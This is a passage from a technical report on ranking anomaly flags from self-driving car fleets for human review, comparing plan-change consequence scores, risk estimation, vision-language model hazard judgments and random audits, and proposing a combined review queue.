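| Both cars (the true scene) | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Car behind missing | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Car ahead missing | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 3.32 |

A simple error count is one missed car in each case, but D is more than 1,000 times higher when the missed car is the one ahead. If the planner were about to change lanes, though, a fast car coming up from behind in the next lane could matter more than anything in front. When Philion and colleagues removed objects from real scenes one at a time, removing the nearest objects didn't always change the plan most.

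PKL measures how much the plan changes, which is not quite the same as danger. If the example is reversed, so that the road is clear and the detector reports a stopped car that does not exist, D is 3.55, slightly higher than for the missed car. Missing a real car could cause a crash, while a false report could cause needless braking, which endangers somebody only if a vehicle is close behind. PKL cannot capture that difference because the calculation assumes that other road users do not react to the car within those few seconds. A team that wants to rank by danger has to simulate the planned path in the true scene as well, with traffic that reacts, and check for collisions and near misses.

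PKL still matched people's judgments of which errors look dangerous better than a standard accuracy score did. The researchers picked scenes where the two scores ranked two sets of errors in opposite order, then asked online workers to choose the more dangerous set. Across 75 scenes and 730 responses, the workers' choices matched PKL's ranking 79% of the time. Some of their comments suggested that they had not fully understood the task, and the study did not test whether their choices matched what would happen on a road. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) later applied PKL to every entry in a public detection contest and found it only somewhat correlated with the usual accuracy measure.

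### How often does the driving change?

*The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (Cong and Luong, 2026) gives some idea of how much a consequence score could shorten a queue. Cong and Luong studied when a car should spend extra computing power on perception. They ran one camera-based detector at low and high resolution and passed both sets of objects to a simple braking controller, which could hold speed, slow down or brake hard. The controller's score got worse if it braked too little, braked unnecessarily or kept changing its decision.

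The higher resolution changed the braking score in 273 of 3,376 frames (8%), and in 8.5% of frames in a larger test of 34,149. These shares understate how often a difference in perception affects braking, because they include frames where the detector reported the same objects at both resolutions. They suggest that a consequence score would filter out most scenes.

In the smaller test, 40% of the scores that changed at the higher resolution got worse. In one frame, the sharper image let the detector find a bus it had missed, but the software wrongly placed the bus in the car's path, so the controller braked hard unnecessarily. Correcting a missed object therefore does not always improve the driving. A fleet team's rerun should also correct the object's position and speed, or the score will mix the effects of two errors.

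Cong and Luong tried to predict which frames would benefit from a high-resolution run, using only information available before it. Neither the detector's uncertainty nor a hand-made measure of how critical the detected objects were beat random choice in any of their ten main tests. Programs trained on past changes in the braking score did beat random choice on braking, but they captured less than half of the possible improvement over it. A program trained in one city did no better than random choice in another. Ranking flags is a different task, since a fleet team can rerun everything after the drive, but these results are a reason to do the rerun rather than guess its outcome from the detector's confidence.

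### A planner's verdict is its own

The score also depends on the planner. Cong and Luong gave the same detections to two published planners in 1,440 recorded situations. The change in resolution altered one planner's safety score in 45 situations and the other's in 5. In a separate comparison between the braking controller and a learned planner, both scores changed in 79 frames, and in 40 of those one improved while the other got worse. Part of this disagreement arises because the learned planner was scored on how closely it matched the human driver's path rather than on safety.

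A fleet team would use its own planner, so it would not have to choose one. But a flag that ranked last under one software release may still rank first under the next. Teams can recompute the scores at each release if they kept the sensor data for low-ranking flags.

A score based on a single decision may not predict how the drive ends either. Cong and Luong replayed situations in a simulator where the car's choices affected what happened next. In 70 replays the outcome over eight seconds changed, and the single-step score had predicted the direction of the change in 57% of them (95% interval 41% to 73%), which is consistent with chance.

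More seriously, rerunning the planner with corrected perception cannot reveal faults in the planner itself. Waymo's cars recognised the school buses they drove past in autumn 2025. A perfect list of objects would have left the planner's plan unchanged, so the consequence score would have been zero for one of the most dangerous faults in the company's recall record. The score would also be zero for the burning vehicle ahead, since the list of objects is already correct.

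### Guessing the true scene

Computing PKL requires knowing what was really there. If a labeller has to mark every flagged scene first, the score saves no work. In *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Antonante, Veer and colleagues use plausible scenes in place of the true one. Suppose the radar detects an obstacle, the camera model does not, and the software uses the camera's result. A monitor detects the conflict and builds alternative scenes that contain the obstacle, perhaps as a car in some and a pedestrian in others.

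A prediction program then generates many possible futures for the perceived scene and for the plausible ones, and gives each future a cost that rises as a collision gets closer. If A is the cost in the perceived scene and B the cost in a plausible one, the relative scenario risk is

R = P(B > θ | A ≤ θ)

This is the probability that the plausible scene is dangerous when the perceived one looks acceptable. The threshold θ adapts to the situation. One setting is the level that 90% of the perceived scene's futures stay below.

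The two costs are related because most of the traffic is the same in both scenes, but the exact relation is unknown, so Antonante and colleagues calculate the lowest risk possible under any relation. Ignoring sampling error, R is at least 1 − 0.05 / 0.90 = 0.94 if only 5% of the plausible futures stay below θ, and at least 0.67 if 30% do. With their alarm level of 0.9, only the first case would trigger a safety manoeuvre. A review team doesn't need an alarm level and could sort its flags by this minimum.

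The method distinguishes the danger of a scene from the danger added by perception errors. Suppose another car cuts in sharply, and the software tracks it correctly but underestimates the speed of a distant cyclist. A monitor that measures only how dangerous the scene is would raise an alarm. The relative risk stays low because the perception error adds almost nothing to the danger.

In a simulator test with 100 hand-designed perception failures, the method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was twice that of the best alternative. Its first alarm came an average of 4.72 seconds before the collision. But the researchers built the plausible scenes by adding small errors to the true ones, typically 0.2 metres in position. The test therefore shows that the risk calculation works when the guessed scene is nearly right, but not how well a monitor would guess the scene from raw sensor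 data, which the paper leaves to future work.

Unlike the car, a fleet team can look at what happened next. A child hidden behind an SUV is in plain view a second later, and a program can trace the child's path backwards to estimate where the child was while hidden. This doesn't work for an object that no sensor ever picked up clearly.

Where the truth remains unclear, the team can weight the score for each possibility by its probability. Suppose the model reports drifting litter ahead and the team estimates a 5% chance that it is something solid. If missing a solid object would score 3.32, as in the earlier example, the expected score is 0.05 × 3.32 ≈ 0.17. That is still nearly 60 times the score of the missed car behind. Because consequences vary so much between errors, a rough probability estimate may be enough to separate the most dangerous flags from the least dangerous, but not to order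 the many in between.

### Learning from bad endings

Another way to tie anomalies to harm is to train a detector on drives that end badly. In *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bastola, Pesé and colleagues (2025) argue that unsupervised detectors cannot tell safety-critical deviations from harmless outliers. Their program learns from simulated drives, some by a competent driver and others that end in a hazard. It then looks for the earliest behaviour that leads towards such an end. It had an AUROC of 0.90 on more than 14,000 simulated drives.

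This comes close to counting a deviation as an anomaly only if it leads to harm, but the test was looser. The labels came from rules for behaviours such as tailgating, zigzagging and sudden turns. The limit for sudden turns was a sideways acceleration of 0.8 metres per second squared, taken from research on when passengers report discomfort. The program also scores how a vehicle drives, so it resembles the braking and swerving triggers more than it resembles a novelty score. It could rank a scene only after the driving had gone wrong, or after a simulator had made it go wrong.

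### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model needs neither a planner nor the true scene to rank flags by danger. It can also judge things that a list of objects leaves out, such as what a line of cones means. But it may treat "odd" and "dangerous" as the same thing, in which case its ranking would be another novelty score that takes a lot of compute to produce.

*Hazard or Anomaly?* (Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can judge danger separately from unfamiliarity. It defines a hazard as something that would realistically cause immediate harm under normal interaction, and an anomaly as something that clearly violates expectations for its surroundings. Its 610 generated images fall into four classes: 213 safe, 113 only anomalous, 111 only hazardous and 173 both. Six models labelled each image for hazard and anomaly separately, under three styles of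 prompt. The tests weighted the four classes equally, so hazardous images made up half of the total weight.

The best F1 for hazards was 0.85, while the better results for anomalies were around 0.7. The table shows three of the hazard results. Its last column can be calculated from the other two, given that half of the images were hazardous.

| Model and prompt | Precision | Recall | Harmless images called hazardous |
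|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with four worked examples | 0.82 | 0.88 | 19% |
| GPT 4.1, reasoning step by step | 0.71 | 0.97 | 40% |
| Ministral 14B, reasoning step by step | 0.60 | 0.99 | 66% |

Gemini 3 Flash with worked examples had the lowest joint error, 0.23. Joint error is the share of individual labels that were wrong, and each image has two labels, one for hazard and one for anomaly. The published precision and recall imply that the model got the hazard label wrong for about 16% of images and the anomaly label wrong for about 31%, so at least about 31% of images had one or both labels wrong.

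Indukuri and colleagues conclude that models often mistake oddness for danger. Their scores support this only indirectly, because they don't separate false hazard labels on odd images from those on ordinary ones. That breakdown greatly affects how much review time a fleet would need. If three of the 10,290 flags in the earlier example involve a hazard, a model with a 19% false-alarm rate would label about 1,950 harmless flags dangerous, and reviewers would need 65 hours instead of 343. But half of the harmless test images were ordinary, while an OOD detector's queue consists mostly of odd scenes. If every false alarm in the test fell on an odd image, the rate for odd images would be 38%, and the review would take about 130 hours. In either case, the model would miss about one hazard in eight.

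The numbers are a rough guide at best. A few non-expert annotators labelled the images and dropped any they could not agree on, which removed some of the borderline cases that a review team most needs help with. The images cover construction sites, disasters and weapons but do not focus on driving, and the models are already dated.

### Overreaction and omission

In *Better Safe Than Sorry?*, Choi, Lee and Song (2025) had found the same bias towards danger in 17 older models. They made 100 pairs of similar images, each with one emergency and one safe scene, such as a person receiving CPR and a training session with a mannequin. The models recognised 70% to 100% of the emergencies but also called 31% to 96% of the safe scenes dangerous. All 17 called seven of the safe images dangerous, including a thunderstorm on a drive-in cinema screen and a poster of a flood. An advertisement on a bus could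 presumably cause the same mistake in traffic.

In most of the errors, the models identified the objects correctly but exaggerated the risk. One answer was that a car's rear-view mirror could blind a cyclist. Telling the models to answer "dangerous" only for a clear and immediate risk reduced false alarms, but the models then missed more emergencies.

Asking about hazards and anomalies separately may help more. When Indukuri and colleagues did this with their own prompt on these image pairs, the models were significantly more accurate on average than when they simply chose between safe and dangerous. The version of the prompt with worked examples had done best on the researchers' own images but did badly on these pairs, so a fleet team should test its prompt on its own scenes.

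Newer research has found both missed hazards and false alarms. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) reports that general models flagged more rule violations than experts did in a set of construction images. It traces false alarms to the models' expectations about which objects appear together, which can outweigh the objects' positions in the image. In road scenes, a model with this bias might report danger whenever a child and a truck appear in the same image, even with a fence between them.

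*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which a model perceives a hazard but calls the scene safe. Three models answered a question about the visible hazard correctly for 48 to 51 of 60 image pairs, but judged the safety of both images correctly for only 15 to 28 pairs. In 61 of the 78 cases where a model called an unsafe image safe, it had perceived the hazard. However, the probability the models assigned to "safe" still separated safe from unsafe images with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.83. This is encouraging for triage, because a team only has to rank the flags, and it should rank them by this probability and ignore the model's safe-or-unsafe answer.

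*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) found that models rarely identified the moment when a robot's situation became unsafe, but several gave warnings before a large proportion of these moments. Showing a model the seconds before a flag may work better than showing it only the flagged frame.

A model can also fail to report a hazard because of how the request is worded. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four models 64 written radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated, life-threatening finding. When asked for all significant findings, the models almost always reported the life-threatening one, but they mentioned it in only 8% to 53% of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. The effect was weaker in 36 written driving scenarios, perhaps because the hazards were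 more conspicuous.

An OOD flag can lead to this kind of narrow question. If the program prompts the model only to judge whether the person in the dinosaur costume is in danger, the answer may be correct but omit the cyclist swerving around them. In a test with 24 cases, Shin found that a separate model with an open-ended task restored every omitted finding. A fleet could likewise use a second model to list anything in the scene that could cause harm. Open-ended questions also give an overcautious model more opportunities to raise false alarms, so the team has to measure how many the second pass adds.

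### Testing on driving video

Dashcam videos are a more relevant test than generated images of weapons and chemical spills. The COOOL benchmark ("Challenge of Out-of-Label") contains over 200 videos with hazards such as kangaroos, wild boars, smoke and drifting plastic bags, alongside ordinary traffic. Entrants in its first contest had to detect when the driver reacted, identify the hazard and describe it.

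*2COOOL* (AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes the follow-up to COOOL, which adds two other collections for a total of about 700 videos. The labels record whether each clip shows a hazard, an accident or neither. They also record how long before the event the clip begins, how severe any crash was and whether the camera car was involved. Entrants' systems have to estimate these facts and then write a short incident report.

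With such labels, a team could sort the clips by novelty, by a vision-language model's estimate of danger, and at random, then count how many labelled hazards each method puts in the top tenth. The collection needs to include clips without an incident, because hazards alone cannot show whether a method overreacts to harmless scenes.

Precision will be lower on a fleet's flags than on this collection, which contains far more hazards than ordinary driving does. The drivers are also human, so the videos can't show what a particular planner would have done. A kangaroo that surprises a person may be easy for a car with lidar. To compute a consequence score, the team would have to estimate the objects' three-dimensional positions from a single camera.

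### What a danger ranking discards

In the earlier hypothetical chain, one perception error in ten changes how the car drives, so 30 of the 300 errors among the 10,290 flags would do so. A perfect consequence score would rank those 30 first, letting reviewers watch them all in an hour, and no novelty score could come close to that ranking.

A danger ranking would put the other 270 errors at the bottom. Many belong there, such as the model mistaking a statue on a distant lawn for a pedestrian. Others had no effect only because of where they happened. Suppose a weakness endangers somebody in one encounter out of 100. The chance that the first ten encounters all pass safely is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so a danger ranking would most likely discard all ten early signs of the weakness. If the fleet meets the same condition 1,000 times a year, about ten of those encounters will probably endanger somebody.

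A novelty ranking would still place those signs high if the scenes looked unusual. It would miss a familiar weakness, such as the utility pole that the software underrated while the map kept the car away from it. To catch such cases, the team can replay the scene without the map edge and try other variations, such as making a car go 20 km/h faster or moving the misread object into the lane. The consequence score is then the share of variations in which the driving becomes dangerous. The statue would still score low unless a variation moved it into the road, so the variations should be fairly realistic. Each one also adds computing time.

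Errors in danger scores are also harder to notice than errors in novelty scores. Reviewers soon notice when a novelty detector fills their queue with people in costumes, but if a danger score wrongly rates closed lanes as harmless, reviewers stop seeing those scenes and can't catch the mistake.

### A combined queue

A sensible approach is to choose most flags for review by danger, some by novelty and the rest at random. The following split is an untested proposal. Suppose the team has 100 hours, enough to review 3,000 of the 10,290 flags at two minutes each.

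| Places | How the program fills them | What they are for |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | Largest effect on the planned driving, across several variations of the scene | Perception errors with consequences |
| 900 | Highest danger estimate from a vision-language model, among the rest | Faults in planning and misunderstood situations |
| 700 | Highest novelty score, among the rest | Weaknesses that have not mattered yet, and scenes worth labelling |
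| 500 | Random choice from the remaining 7,790 flags | Measuring what the rankings leave out |

Reserving separate places for each list is safer than ranking all flags by one weighted total. A planner fault can have a consequence score of zero, which could lower its total even when the vision-language model estimates high danger. Separate places also let the team compare the lists. If the 900 flags chosen by the vision-language model contain hazards at no higher a rate than the 500 random ones, the team should spend those review hours elsewhere.

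The random share is used to estimate what the rest of the flags contain, but a busy team will be most tempted to cut it because it finds the least. Each audited flag represents about 16 of the 7,790. If reviewers find errors in eight of the 500 audited flags, the pool probably contains about 125 such flags, with a 95% range of roughly 54 to 246. One hazard in the audit would suggest about 16 in the pool, with a range of one to nearly 90. Even with that much uncertainty, the team would know that its danger scores are missing something, and it may be able to see what by examining the scene.

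Reviewers should receive all 3,000 flags in mixed order, without knowing which list each came from, since it is easy to dismiss a flag marked "random audit" without looking closely. The program should also store every score with the version of the software that produced it. When a new planner comes out, it can rescore the whole pool, including the flags that nobody watched.

None of this covers scenes that the OOD detector never flagged, which need their own random audit. A consequence score can help there too, because it requires a suspected error, such as a conflict between radar and camera, but doesn't require the scene to look strange. Running it across ordinary drives might find a half-hidden pedestrian in a scene the detector didn't flag.
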